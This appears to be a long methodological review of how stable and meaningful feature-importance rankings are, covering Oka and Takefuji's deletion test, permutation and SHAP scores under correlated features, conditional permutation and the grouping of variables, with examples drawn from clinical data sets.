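Oka and Takefuji argue that a ranking that changes this much after losing 0.05 percent of its inputs reflects accidents of one data set and should not inform decisions about screening, resources or clinical guidelines. They defend the strict rule because measures based on shared features miss changes in order, and people interpret the order. They report the same conclusions when they deleted up to ten features and when they compared lists of 10 to 25 features. They recommend variance ranking and Spearman correlation because these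 are stable and, in their view, predict as well or better.

They also reject a common defence of unstable rankings, which compares a model to a sports team. The defence is that a model should change when it loses its best feature, just as a team changes its strategy and relies more on other players when a star leaves. Oka and Takefuji call this misleading because, unlike a team adapting its strategy, a model redistributes weights through "stochastic processes and greedy optimization", without reasoning about causes.

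### Does passing the test mean anything?

Oka and Takefuji acknowledge that the two methods that passed could not have failed, because deleting a feature never changes the other features' univariate scores. Any fixed ordering of the 1,936 features, even an alphabetical one, would also earn the label "Consistent", so passing gives no evidence that the top features are related to survival.

The variance ranking doesn't use the outcome, so shuffling the survival records at random would not change it. It also depends on the units of measurement, and the researchers did not rescale the data. A mutation recorded as 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so it is unlikely to outrank measurements that span a wider range. The top 20 features by variance all have the prefix "rs_", which marks one type of measurement.

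The paper explains this prefix as "Reference SNP cluster ID", a label for a common one-letter difference in inherited DNA. Other descriptions of the data contradict that. Abzu's *Multi-omics analysis made easy*, a software company's walkthrough of the same 705 patients and 1,936 features, lists four kinds of measurement: the number of copies of each gene in the tumour, mutations, gene expression (how active a gene is) and protein levels. It describes APOB and VWDE, which Oka and Takefuji list as rs_APOB and rs_VWDE, as gene-expression features. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Multi-Omics-Based Breast Cancer Prediction* (2026) counts 604 gene-expression features, 860 copy-number features and 223 protein features in what appears to be the same data. That leaves 249 for mutations and none for inherited variants.

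The prefix therefore almost certainly means gene expression, so rs_ADH1B measures how active the gene was in the biopsy, which depends on what kinds of cells the biopsy contained. This changes the medical interpretation, because the paper presents rs_ADH1B as a known breast cancer risk factor related to alcohol metabolism and cites a study of inherited ADH1B variants.

Another example is PLIN1, a gene active in fat cells. The paper criticises XGBoost for ranking PLIN1 highly, because the gene probably reflects fat around the tumour. Yet PLIN1 is also 18th in the Spearman ranking, which the paper praises for finding meaningful markers. That ranking also contains FABP4 and AQP7, two more genes typical of fat cells, and three closely related genes for alcohol-processing enzymes, ADH1A, ADH1B and ADH1C.

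Overlap of this kind may explain much of what happened to the random forest. Ten features joined its list after the deletion, and five of them (ADH1B, ADH1C, PLIN1, FABP4 and AQP7) are in the Spearman top 20. The forest's original list shared only two features with the Spearman ranking. We would expect this if many features carry much the same information and each run of the forest happens to pick different ones.

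The accuracy figures do not help to choose between the methods. Since 611 of the 705 patients survived, a rule that predicts survival for everyone is right 86.7 percent of the time. The best method in the table gets about 14 more patients right than this rule and about 7 more than the worst method. The variance ranking detected about 21 of the 94 deaths, and the random forest's ranking detected about 19. Spearman correlation came fifth on all three of the paper's performance measures, behind three methods that failed the consistency test.

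For every method, the researchers measured accuracy by giving the top 20 features to a new random forest, not by testing the model that produced the ranking. This is a reasonable way to compare lists of features. But the 0.881 in the XGBoost row is the accuracy of a random forest, so the study does not directly show that an accurate XGBoost model had an unstable ranking.

When there are more features than patients, infinitely many sets of linear regression coefficients fit the 705 outcomes exactly, and the software returns the set whose squares have the smallest sum. A ranking of these coefficients means very little. Linear regression still kept 17 of its 19 features because the software used the same rule to choose a solution both times.

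Chance plays a large part in the random forest's ranking. With the software's default settings, each split chooses from a random 44 of the 1,936 features, the square root of the total. In a forest of 100 trees, any given feature is therefore available for the first split of only about two trees. Oka and Takefuji mention that the ranking varied modestly with the random seed, but they don't report how many of the top 20 features change when only the seed changes, so we can't tell how many of the ten lost features dropped out because of the deletion.

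The XGBoost result is the best evidence for their argument, since its ranking was identical for every seed they tried and the deletion must have caused the whole change. The importance score may partly explain why the ranking changed. By default, XGBoost reports the average gain per split, so a feature that was useful in a single split can rank above one that the model used dozens of times, and rankings based on a few splits change easily.

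The study's pass-or-fail rule gives the lasso and XGBoost the same label, although the lasso lost only one of 19 features and kept its first five in order, while XGBoost lost 15. As Oka and Takefuji correctly note, counting shared features ignores order, but rank correlations and similar measures account for order and also show how large a change was.

A more basic problem is that a correct ranking can still fail the test. In the earlier example with A, B and a noisy copy of A, permutation importance gives A 0.98, B 0.50 and the copy zero. If we delete A and retrain, the copy gets a coefficient of 0.63 and an importance of 2 × 0.63² = 0.79, which moves it from last place to first. These figures are for the best possible model with unlimited data, so neither chance nor a poor algorithm caused the change.

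A misleading ranking can also pass. When the copy is as informative as A, B ranks first with 0.50, and A and the copy tie at 0.27, even though A is a much better predictor than B. The ranking passes because deleting B has no effect on the other two.

This also answers their objection to the star-player analogy, which does not require a model to think like a coach. Once the information that made the noisy copy redundant is gone, any good predictor would use the copy, so it becomes important. Randomness cannot be the general explanation either, because linear regression, the lasso and principal component analysis all failed, and Oka and Takefuji describe all three as fully deterministic.

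These objections do not undermine their practical warning that nobody should read the top 20 from the random forest or XGBoost as a list of the molecules that matter most to survival in breast cancer. But the recommended alternatives do not solve the problem, because they avoid instability by ignoring how the features relate to one another, and variance ranking also ignores the patients' survival.

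### Replies from researchers they criticised

Takefuji has made similar criticisms in letters to journals, and some of the researchers he criticised have replied in print. Fraunhoffer, Iovanna and Dusetti, for example, published a *Reply to the Letter to the Editor regarding ‘Chi-squared and P-values’* in *Annals of Oncology* in 2025.

A fuller exchange in *Briefings in Bioinformatics* concerned CircRM, a system that detects chemical modifications on circular RNA (RNA molecules whose ends are joined in a loop) from sequencing data. Its developers had used SHAP to identify the important features. In *Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution for circRNA modification profiling*, Oka, Takemura and Takefuji (2026) objected that good predictions do not show that a ranking is biologically reliable. They argued that tree models favour features with many distinct values, such as a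 position along a gene, over sparse yes-or-no features that describe the sequence. They also pointed out that SHAP values depend on the background data used for comparison. They proposed selecting features by variance, merging similar ones, and adding rank correlations.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Response to “Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution”*, corrected the letter's claim that a single model mixed continuous signal measurements with sequence features. The team had trained two separate XGBoost models. One predicted modifications from the sequencing signal, and the other, which produced the SHAP ranking, used sequence features from the genome. Li and colleagues added that they used SHAP to explore which features might be associated with the predictions, not as proof of a biological mechanism. They said they would consider the suggested methods in future work.

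The correction resolves the complaint about mixing signal and sequence data, but not the others. The second model still includes positions and distances, which are continuous and may well overlap, and Li and colleagues did not report whether the ranking changes when one of these is missing. The correction also creates a problem, because if the ranking comes from a different model than the one that detects modifications, it cannot explain how the detector works.

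In *Response to “Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design”*, Gu and Zhang (2025) responded to a comment on their field that recommended ranking features by variance and merging similar ones. They agreed that feature importance has no ground truth, and proposed checking SHAP results against expert knowledge or synthetic data with known answers. They considered the recommended methods useful for exploring some kinds of data, but advised caution with noisy or nonlinear experimental systems.

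### Measuring how far features move

Before the breast cancer study, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023) had used a graded measure, the normalized movement rate, in *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*. It starts with the same deletion. The researcher removes the top feature, retrains the model, ranks the remaining features again with SHAP, adds up how many places they have moved, and divides the total by the largest movement possible. This continues until only two features remain, and the movement rate is the average over all the steps. A value of 0 means that the order never changed, and values near 1 mean that it changed almost completely.

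Salih and colleagues applied this to nine heart measurements from the MRI scans of 2,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models predicted whether each person was male or female. Four of the nine measurements can be calculated exactly from four others. For each side of the heart, stroke volume, the amount of blood pumped per beat, is a chamber's volume when full minus its volume after it contracts, and ejection fraction is stroke volume divided by the full volume.

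Five types of model all had an accuracy of about 0.84, but their movement rates were very different.

| Model | Movement rate |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.14 |
| Single decision tree | 0.43 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.58 |

All five models ranked the mass of the left ventricle first, but they disagreed about most of the other variables. The ejection fraction of the right ventricle ranked third in the logistic regression and eighth in the decision tree. Rankings also changed a great deal within a single model when variables were deleted. In the decision tree, the full volume of the left ventricle started last, then rose to fifth of eight, second of seven, and first of six after successive deletions.

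The random forest's order changed much less than the other models' did, so these results are less damning than labelling every model "Inconsistent" suggests. The forest had been one of the less stable methods in the breast cancer study. With nine features, every split has a good chance of including a useful one, whereas with 1,936 features and 100 trees, most useful features are rarely considered. Stability therefore depends on the model, the settings and the data together, and a result for "random forests" from one study does not carry over to the next.

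To test whether overlap was the cause, Salih and colleagues converted the nine measurements into four uncorrelated principal components and trained the models again. The components then ranked in the same order in four of the five models, and the decision tree's ranking differed only in the order of two components.

Interpretations of a high movement rate differ. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, treats a large shift as a sign that redundant or weak features have replaced more informative ones, and that the explanation may not reflect how the model actually makes its predictions. For the heart data, only the point about redundancy fits well. The left ventricle's volume was informative, but the tree made little use of it while other measurements supplied the same information, so its low score accurately described that tree.

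Changes in accuracy can be just as ambiguous. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) points out that deleting an important feature may not lower accuracy if a correlated feature is still in the model, and that accuracy can even rise. Many evaluations assume instead that deleting an important feature must make predictions much worse.

Salih and colleagues also proposed a ranking based on the whole sequence of deletions, in which features that reach the top sooner score better. As a benchmark, they ordered the measurements by how much they are known to differ between men and women. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.61 with this benchmark, against 0.38 for the ordinary SHAP ranking. However, the benchmark considers each measurement separately, so it favours rankings that give full credit to overlapping features. The gap between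 the two correlations is also weak evidence because there were only nine features.

### Results from smaller clinical data sets

Clinical models usually have far fewer features than the breast cancer data, and the reported changes are milder. In *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 180 people with biopsy-confirmed diabetic kidney disease. Of the 168 with follow-up data, 79 died, started dialysis or received a transplant. The researchers used the lasso to cut 41 candidate features to nine, trained eight kinds of model on 134 patients, and applied SHAP to the best four.

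The kidney function estimate eGFR ranked first in three of the four models. When the researchers deleted it and retrained, creatinine ranked first in all three. They reported that the other features, specifically albumin and the immune protein C3, kept stable positions. In the fourth model, the count of red blood cells in urine ranked first, and deleting it did not change the relative importance of the other features. Qian and colleagues concluded that the features were robust.

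Creatinine is used to calculate eGFR, so it was the closest substitute the models had. Its rise, as expected from the noisy-copy example, is partly reassuring because the models kept relying on kidney function, whichever measurement represented it. But the ranking would have failed the strict test. In the logistic regression, the three strongest features were originally eGFR, albumin and C3, and after eGFR was deleted, creatinine overtook both albumin and C3.

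In the same study, the leading features had similarly strong individual correlations with the outcome. The Spearman correlation was −0.48 for eGFR, 0.48 for the urine protein α1-microglobulin, and 0.46 for creatinine. With 168 patients, each has a standard error of about 0.06, which is too large to determine their order. C3 had a weaker correlation than any of the three but still ranked above creatinine in the logistic regression. Creatinine ranked low there because it overlapped with eGFR, so its rank was a poor guide to its relationship with the disease.

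Qian and colleagues also suggest that their models revealed the value of C3 and urinary red blood cells by capturing nonlinear patterns that traditional methods miss. The evidence for this is weak, because C3 was one of the top three features in logistic regression, a traditional linear method, and ranked lower in naive Bayes, which is not one.

One reason for the apparent stability is that the lasso had already removed some overlapping variables. The 41 candidates included blood urea nitrogen, total urine protein and four individual urine proteins. Of these, only microalbumin and α1-microglobulin were selected. A test that starts after this selection can show how deleting a variable affects the final nine, but not whether the lasso would select the same nine in another sample of 134 patients.

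Lee and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on medical data. In their simulations, the ranking survived the loss of features but not the loss of patients. They also removed features and patients from six public data sets with between 198 and 1,569 patients, covering inflammatory bowel disease, diabetic eye disease, heart failure, survival after chest surgery, heart abnormalities and breast cancer. On these data sets, both kinds of loss changed the ranking, and the further performance fell, the further the ranks moved from the original.

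At similar levels of accuracy, removing features changed the ranking less than removing patients did in the three smallest data sets, which had fewer than 300 patients each, and more in the three largest. Only two of the six differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. The split by size makes sense if large studies have more patients than they need, but six data sets are too few to establish a pattern.

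Lee and colleagues suspected that correlations explained the difference from the simulations. They repeated the experiment on five of the data sets after deleting the weaker member of every pair whose correlation exceeded a limit, which they lowered in stages. They used four measures of stability for each data set, and in 16 of the 20 results, removing more of the correlation shifted the comparison in favour of deleting features. This supports the prediction from the formulas, since it matters less which features are present when they overlap less.

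SysBioBig's *New article published on IEEE Access*, an announcement from the Italian group on the team, overstates these results. It says that limiting the number of features preserves the validity of feature importance much better than limiting the number of patients. This was true of the simulated data, but on real patients it held clearly in only one of six data sets. For those patients, the study measured how closely each ranking matched the full-data ranking, which may itself have been wrong.

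## Choosing the score and the list of variables

Anyone who produces a ranking first has to choose a score and a list of variables, and both choices depend on what the ranking is for.

### Four questions and the scores that answer them

Most rankings are meant to answer one of four questions. The question determines which scores to use and how they should respond when a close substitute for a feature is added to the data.

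| Question | Scores that answer it | Correct reaction to a close substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Does this feature, on its own, track the outcome? | Univariate scores | No change |
| Does it add anything to the other features? | Drop-and-refit importance, conditional permutation | A fall, to zero if the substitute is exact |
| How should features share the credit for information they have in common? | Shapley shares | The feature and its substitute split the credit |
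| What does this trained model rely on? | Permutation importance, interventional SHAP | None for the existing model; a retrained model needs a new ranking |

The first question suits an early search for markers worth studying in the laboratory. The second suits a hospital deciding whether to pay for one more blood test, where a redundant test should get a low score. The third suits someone who wants scores that add up to a total, such as the share of variance explained. The fourth suits people who build or audit a model.

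Analysts often use permutation importance to answer the first question, but it can be wrong in both directions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give examples of features that are independent of the outcome but have nonzero permutation importance, and of features that are associated with the outcome but have zero importance. The noisy copy of A is in the second group. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.63, but the best model doesn't use it, so shuffling it doesn't change the predictions.

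A variant of the second question, often closer to what a clinician wants to know, replaces "all the other features" with a fixed reference set, such as age, sex and creatinine. In the refitting version that Ewald and colleagues describe, the analyst trains one model on the reference set and another on the reference set plus the new marker. The score is the difference between the two models' errors. Neither model contains any other variable, so adding or deleting other columns cannot change the score. If B is the reference set, A scores 0.49 however many copies of A are in the file. The analyst has to justify the reference set, because a different one may give a different score.

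In *xplainfi*, an R package for computing importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a score can describe: one trained model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the true relationship in the population. A score for a single model describes only that model. A statement about the algorithm requires retraining on many resamples of the data. A statement about the population also requires the strongest predictor the analyst can build, because nobody can observe the best possible one.

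### What goes wrong when one correlated feature is shuffled

Permutation importance is popular because it needs no retraining. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that it can be highly misleading when features are correlated and the model is flexible. Their simplest example is a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the score depends on the model's predictions for these pregnant men.

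They explain the damage with a random forest and two features that run from 0 to 1. The argument goes like this:

1. The outcome is the first feature plus a little noise. The second feature has no effect, but its correlation with the first is 0.9, so patients with a high value on one nearly always have a high value on the other.
2. Shuffling the second feature gives some patients a first value of 0.9 and a second value of 0.1. The training data contain almost nobody like that.
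3. Every tree must still put this imaginary patient in a leaf. Trees that mainly split on the first feature predict about 0.9. Other trees split on the second feature, which was a good stand-in during training, and put the patient among people with low values on both features and low outcomes.
4. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction falls well below 0.9. The error rises, and the second feature gets a positive score although it has no effect.

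If the two features were independent, the training data would include real patients with values near 0.9 and 0.1, and the trees would have learned that the second feature makes no difference. Neural networks go wrong in another way. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on data of this kind, predictions varied much more from one network to another in the empty corners than where there were data.

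Their main experiment used ten features with known coefficients. Five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained models on 2,000 observations and repeated this 50 times. When all the features were independent, linear regression, random forests and neural networks all recovered the right order. Then they took two of the five features with equal coefficients and raised the correlation between them to 0.9. The forests and the networks ranked this pair above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the right order.

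In a second version, the correlated pair had coefficients of 0.8, which should have ranked them fourth from the bottom on average. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the pair still ranked at least one place too high with 5,000 observations.

This is consistent with the example of A, whose permutation importance fell when a copy was added to the data. A and its copy carry the same information, so the best model divides one effect between them. Each feature in Hooker and colleagues' pair has its own effect, and the best model keeps both coefficients at 1 however strongly the two are correlated. Any rise in their scores therefore comes from error in the forest or the network.

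Linear models can also make irrelevant features look important. The earlier model that subtracts an irrelevant feature from its copy was constructed, but Ewald and colleagues got a similar one by ordinary fitting. They trained a linear model with interactions on 7,000 observations, and it included 0.36 times one of two nearly identical irrelevant features minus 0.36 times the other. Permutation importance marked both as relevant.

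*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme numbers, from a linear regression with interactions fitted to the Boston housing data. Shuffling the zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220. Guessing the average for every house gives a squared error of only 84, so the model did much worse than that on the shuffled data. When the shuffling was restricted to plausible values, zoning's importance score fell to 0.72 and it no longer ranked first. SHAP had the same problem. For one house with an actual value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the property tax variable received a SHAP value of 448, because the calculation included imaginary houses with predicted values as low as −1,000.

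A random forest cannot produce numbers like these, because each of its predictions is an average of outcomes in the training data. On the same housing data, restricting the shuffling changed the forest's scores much less. An analyst should worry most about models whose predictions have no limits. With a forest, the analyst should mainly look for correlated features that are scored too high.

### Hooker and colleagues' remedies

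Hooker and colleagues recommend two changes, separately or together. The first is to retrain the model after deleting or shuffling the feature, to avoid using predictions for impossible patients. The second is to replace the feature's values with simulated ones that are plausible given the patient's other features. In their simulation, all versions ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and under squared error they estimate the same quantity. Every version requires fitting at least one extra model.

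Retraining after an ordinary shuffle can still make useless features look important when they are correlated with useful ones. Hooker and colleagues added useless features to the data, each with a correlation of 0.7 with a useful one, and tested whether the added group improved the predictions. At a 5 percent threshold, the test should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The rate was far higher in many settings with shuffled replacements, but stayed near 5 percent with plausible simulated ones. They therefore regard simulating plausible values and then retraining as the gold standard.

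These remedies also change what the score measures, so they suit an analyst who wants to know what a feature adds to the others, but not one who wants to know the size of its effect. Borgonovo and colleagues computed the true conditional scores for the ten-feature simulation. With a correlation of 0.9, each member of the pair scores 0.033, less than the 0.044 of the feature whose coefficient is 0.5. For an analyst interested in coefficients, ordinary shuffling puts the pair too high and the remedies put it far too low. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies give correlated features low scores, and suggest removing such features jointly to see what they contribute together.

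### The case for shuffling anyway

Defenders of shuffling reply that it describes what the model does, including for unusual inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* supports this with a loan experiment. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values, and replaced as many as ten of the top features with their average values, one at a time. The predicted default risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one, because the conditional ranking gives credit to features the model doesn't use, and changing those doesn't affect the prediction. For a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, the interventional version is clearly better.

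The same paper has an experiment that favours conditional SHAP. It used the real activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. In rankings from a lasso fitted to these data, conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP at every position in the list. Conditional SHAP gives some credit to a true gene that the lasso dropped in favour of a correlated one, whereas interventional SHAP gives it none. Conditional SHAP can also credit correlated genes that have no effect, but a laboratory that can test many candidates will usually accept these false positives.

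Hooker and colleagues largely concede the point about models. They say their criticism concerns inference about the world, not a "model audit", which treats a trained model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) also accepts that testing a model outside its data is useful for debugging and robustness checks, but argues that the results there are very hard to interpret.

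The loan experiment supports shuffling less than it seems to, because it used a logistic regression, which applies the same weights to impossible applicants as to real ones. A forest's predictions for combinations of values missing from its training data depend on where its trees happened to split, and may have no bearing on any real patient. Shuffling a forest's features is a sensible audit when impossible inputs could occur, for instance when a laboratory system attaches results to the wrong patients. For ordinary use, an auditor would learn more by substituting plausible values.

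### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation keeps the trained model but shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe a version that works with any model:

1. Train the predictive model, and keep some patients for testing.
2. Train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict the feature of interest from all the other features.
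3. Subtract the second model's prediction from each test patient's actual value. The remainder is what the other features do not explain.
4. Shuffle the remainders among the test patients, and add each one to the new patient's predicted value.
5. Run the original model on the altered data and record the rise in error. Repeat the shuffling several times and average the results.

Consider a model that uses a patient's weight yesterday and today. One patient weighed 80 kilograms yesterday and 80.6 today, so the remainder, the part of today's weight that yesterday's doesn't predict, is about 0.6. Shuffling the remainders might give this patient another patient's remainder of −0.4 and so a weight of 79.6 today, which is plausible. Ordinary shuffling of today's weights could have given this patient a weight of 110 kilograms.

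In the example with A, one equally good copy and B, the other features leave 19 percent of A's variance unexplained, so A's conditional permutation importance is 2 × 0.368² × 0.19 = 0.052. This is exactly twice its drop-and-refit loss. Hooker and colleagues prove that this relationship holds for linear models, so the two scores always give the same ranking for these models.

Chamma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 300 observations and 100 features in ten correlated blocks. Only five features affected the outcome. As the correlation within the blocks rose to 0.8, ordinary permutation wrongly flagged far more than 5 percent of the irrelevant features as significant, while the conditional version stayed at 5 percent. They found the same result in another experiment with sample sizes from 100 to 1,000 and five kinds of relationship with the outcome. They also proved that,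 for linear models, a larger test set does not fix the false positives from ordinary permutation.

However, the two methods were almost equally good at ranking the important features above the others. The evidence therefore gives much stronger support for using conditional permutation to decide which features to include in a ranking than for using it to improve their order.

A feature can also matter a great deal and still have a near-zero conditional score. In Ewald and colleagues' simulation, the outcome is calculated from the fourth and fifth features, and the third is a close substitute for the fourth. They say that only the fifth adds anything once the others are known. By their formula, the fourth adds something too, but only about 1 percent as much as the fifth, which is too little to notice on a bar chart.

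### Newer methods for correlated data

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns step 4, because moving a remainder from one patient to another is not always valid. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) states that the remainder must be independent of the other features, which holds for normally distributed data but not in general. *LUCID* (2026) examines a case in which the spread of one feature depends on another. A blood marker, for example, might vary widely in severe disease and hardly at all in healthy people. Shuffled remainders then give the right average importance but the wrong importance for individual patients, so a ranking for a subgroup, such as patients with mild disease, could be wrong.

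Borgonovo and colleagues use ranks to convert each feature to a normal scale, shuffle the residuals, and convert the values back, which keeps every value within the range of the real data. They prove that the method is exact if the converted features are jointly normal. In their rerun of the ten-feature simulation, it came close to the true scores for linear regression and neural networks, and was more variable for random forests. Ordinary shuffling inflated the scores of the correlated pair only in the random forest in their rerun, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found the problem in neural networks too. The size of the error therefore probably depends on how the network was trained.

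Clinical data mix numbers with categories such as sex or disease stage, which the normal scale does not suit. The *xplainfi* package offers two tree-based methods that can simulate both kinds of data, one slower but more flexible than the other. *TRIP* (2025) gives a statistical test of whether impossible combinations have inflated an ordinary permutation ranking. In one of its simulations, two features depended strongly on each other but had zero correlation, as happens with a U-shaped relationship, and ordinary shuffling still overstated their importance. A table of correlations alone therefore cannot show that shuffling is safe.

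*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different repair, specific to random forests. The method separates each variable from those correlated with it before scoring, so that strong correlated variables cannot mask it. An analyst who uses it should report that the score comes closer to answering the first question, what a feature can do without its substitutes.

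For a list of ten or twenty variables, drop-and-refit is usually the simplest way to measure what each one adds, because it doesn't require modeling how the features depend on one another. Conditional permutation is more attractive when the predictive model is slow to train. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), standard t-tests are not valid for either score, so computing p-values requires special methods.

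### A score that deletions cannot raise

Catav and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by first listing the properties that a score for scientific discovery should have. Let ν(S) be the predictive power of the best model that uses only the features in S. They require three things of the score:

- **Marginal contribution:** a feature's score is at least the gain from adding it to all the other features.
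- **Elimination:** deleting other features can lower a feature's score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.
- **Minimalism:** the score is the smallest one that satisfies the other two requirements.

They prove that only one score qualifies, marginal contribution feature importance:

$$I(f) = \max_{S \subseteq F} \big[\nu(S \cup \{f\}) - \nu(S)\big]$$

where F is the full set of features. The proof is short. Take the subset S for which adding f gives the largest gain, and delete every feature outside S except f. The first requirement now says that f scores at least this gain. By the second, restoring the deleted features cannot lower the score. So f must score at least the maximum gain, and the third requirement rules out anything higher.

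Catav and colleagues tested the new score by predicting tumour subtype from 50 genes in 571 breast cancer patients. They ranked the genes, added three duplicates of the top one, and ranked them again. The top five did not change under the new score. Under Shapley values, the gene that had been third replaced the duplicated gene in first place.

They also measured how well each ranking agreed with existing knowledge about genes and breast cancer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the top five genes, the new score reached 0.85, against 0.70 for Shapley values and 0.21 for drop-and-refit. But a simple univariate score also reached 0.85 there, and it matched the new score on four of the five list lengths, falling behind only on the top 20 (0.82 against 0.88). In this data set the new score had little advantage over the univariate score, which takes the least computation, probably because few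 genes were informative only in combination with others.

The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 50 genes, there are about 563 trillion subsets to which a given gene could be added. Catav and colleagues instead sampled 32,768 random orderings of the genes, which still required logistic regressions for up to 1.6 million subsets. With perfect estimates of predictive power, sampling can only make the scores too low. With real data, noise can also make them too high, because each score is the maximum of many estimates, and the maximum tends to be one that was high by luck.

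The guarantee covers scores, not ranks, as Catav and colleagues point out. The order can change with the earlier pair C and D, which are negatively correlated and strengthen each other. With both in the data, C ranks above B. Deleting D lowers C's score and leaves B's unchanged, so B overtakes C. No score rose, but this method's ranking would still fail the remove-the-top-feature test.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) objects to the first requirement, marginal contribution. Suppose a blood test is sensitive to room temperature. The temperature has no connection with the disease, but knowing it corrects the test result and improves prediction, so the requirement gives it a positive score. The paper argues for a rule that gives such a feature zero importance. That is sensible for someone looking for causes, but someone designing a diagnostic procedure would want to know that measuring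 the temperature improves prediction.

### Fixing the list of variables

Every importance score except the univariate ones depends on which other variables are in the list, so the choice of list partly determines which variable ranks first. It is safest to write down the list before modelling, with a reason for each variable, and to include only what a doctor would know at the time of prediction. If the list changes later, the paper should show the ranking from the original list beside the new one.

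With conditional SHAP, the list of variables affects the importance scores even after the model is trained. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a model trained on four features to predict death within five years among 25,535 participants in an American health survey. The researchers explained the model twice, once with the four features and once with body mass index as a fifth. Although the model did not use body mass index, the index received a share of the importance and the shares of the other features fell. A report that uses conditional SHAP should therefore list the variables used for the explanation as well as those used for training.

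Readers also need to know which available variables the researchers did not use. In the study of IgA nephropathy that ranked lambda deposits first, readers can judge that result only because the paper also reports the figures for kappa. A short table would be enough, listing each omitted variable, the reason for omitting it, and how well the retained variables predict it. The second model in conditional permutation gives that last figure, and unlike a correlation, it can detect when several variables together substitute for the omitted one. If the retained variables predict an omitted variable well, readers can't infer anything from its absence about its relation to the disease.

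**Calculated quantities.** A ranking should mark every variable that is calculated from others in the list, because scores that measure added information are misleading for them. Suppose a list contains creatinine, age, sex and the eGFR that a laboratory calculated from them. The formula gives eGFR exactly from the other three, and it can be reversed to get age from eGFR, creatinine and sex, apart from rounding. With enough data and a flexible model, eGFR, creatinine and age would all have drop-and-refit scores near zero, even if kidney function and age were the two strongest predictors of the outcome. The analyst should keep either the calculated value or its ingredients. If both are needed for a clinical reason, the paper should score them together.

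Many medical papers first use a method such as the lasso to cut a long list of variables to a short one, then rank the remaining variables on the same patients. The final chart leaves out the variables that were dropped, and the best of a long list can look strong by chance alone. Qian and colleagues' study of diabetic kidney disease had 134 patients and 41 candidate variables. With those numbers, the strongest of 41 independent, useless variables would typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the outcome, which would look statistically significant if that variable were tested alone.

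A selection method can also discard the wrong variables. Hooker and colleagues describe an analyst who repeatedly deletes the feature with the lowest permutation importance. Because shuffling inflates the scores of correlated features in flexible models, this procedure can keep a correlated pair and delete features with larger effects. Recomputing the scores after each deletion, which protected A in the earlier example, does not help if every new round has the same error.

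Scoring the final features on patients who were not used to select them removes the advantage those features gained by luck. When there are too few patients for that, the analyst can repeat the whole selection on resamples and report how often each candidate was selected. At the least, the analyst should state in the caption how many candidates there were and that the same patients were used for selection, as in "ranking of nine features that the lasso selected from 41 candidates in the same data". Wang and colleagues went further and published rankings of all their candidates and of the final eight.

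## Grouping correlated variables

Group importance is a single score for several related features. It suits features that carry much the same information, so when a paper needs both eGFR and creatinine, the analyst can give the pair one score. A feature and its copies then share one bar on the chart, with no need to divide the credit among them. The analyst still has to decide which features belong together and how to score them jointly.

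### Forming the groups

In *groupShapley* (2021), Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas describe grouping features either by what they mean or by how strongly they depend on one another.

Grouping by meaning relies on subject knowledge. Creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and urine protein, all in Wang and colleagues' final model, would form a kidney group. Other groups could contain all the readings from one device, or a quantity and everything calculated from it. An analyst can write these groups down before seeing any scores and reuse them in the next study. But the groups don't always have clean boundaries. eGFR depends on age and sex as well as creatinine, so a "kidney" group and a "demographics" group overlap however the analyst draws them. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping, and suggest explaining the same predictions with several groupings.

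Grouping by dependence uses a clustering algorithm. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial from the developers of a widely used Python library, gives an example with the standard breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours. A random forest classifies about 97 percent of the test tumours correctly. Yet shuffling any one feature lowers accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, and the changes on the test data look like chance. Taken literally, no feature matters to a model that is nearly always right. The explanation is that if someone shuffles the perimeter, the trees still have the radius and the area. The tutorial then does the following:

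1. Compute the Spearman correlation between every pair of features.
2. Convert each correlation to a distance, 1 minus its absolute value, so that features that rise and fall together are close.
3. Join the closest features, then the closest clusters, until everything forms one tree. The tutorial uses Ward's method, which favours compact clusters.
4. Look at the tree and choose a height at which to cut it, here 1. Features joined below the cut form a cluster.
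5. Keep the first feature in each cluster and train a new forest.

The new forest also reaches about 97 percent accuracy. Permutation importance is more informative for this smaller model, because the model no longer has several close copies of a shuffled feature to use instead. The test set has only about 140 tumours, too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

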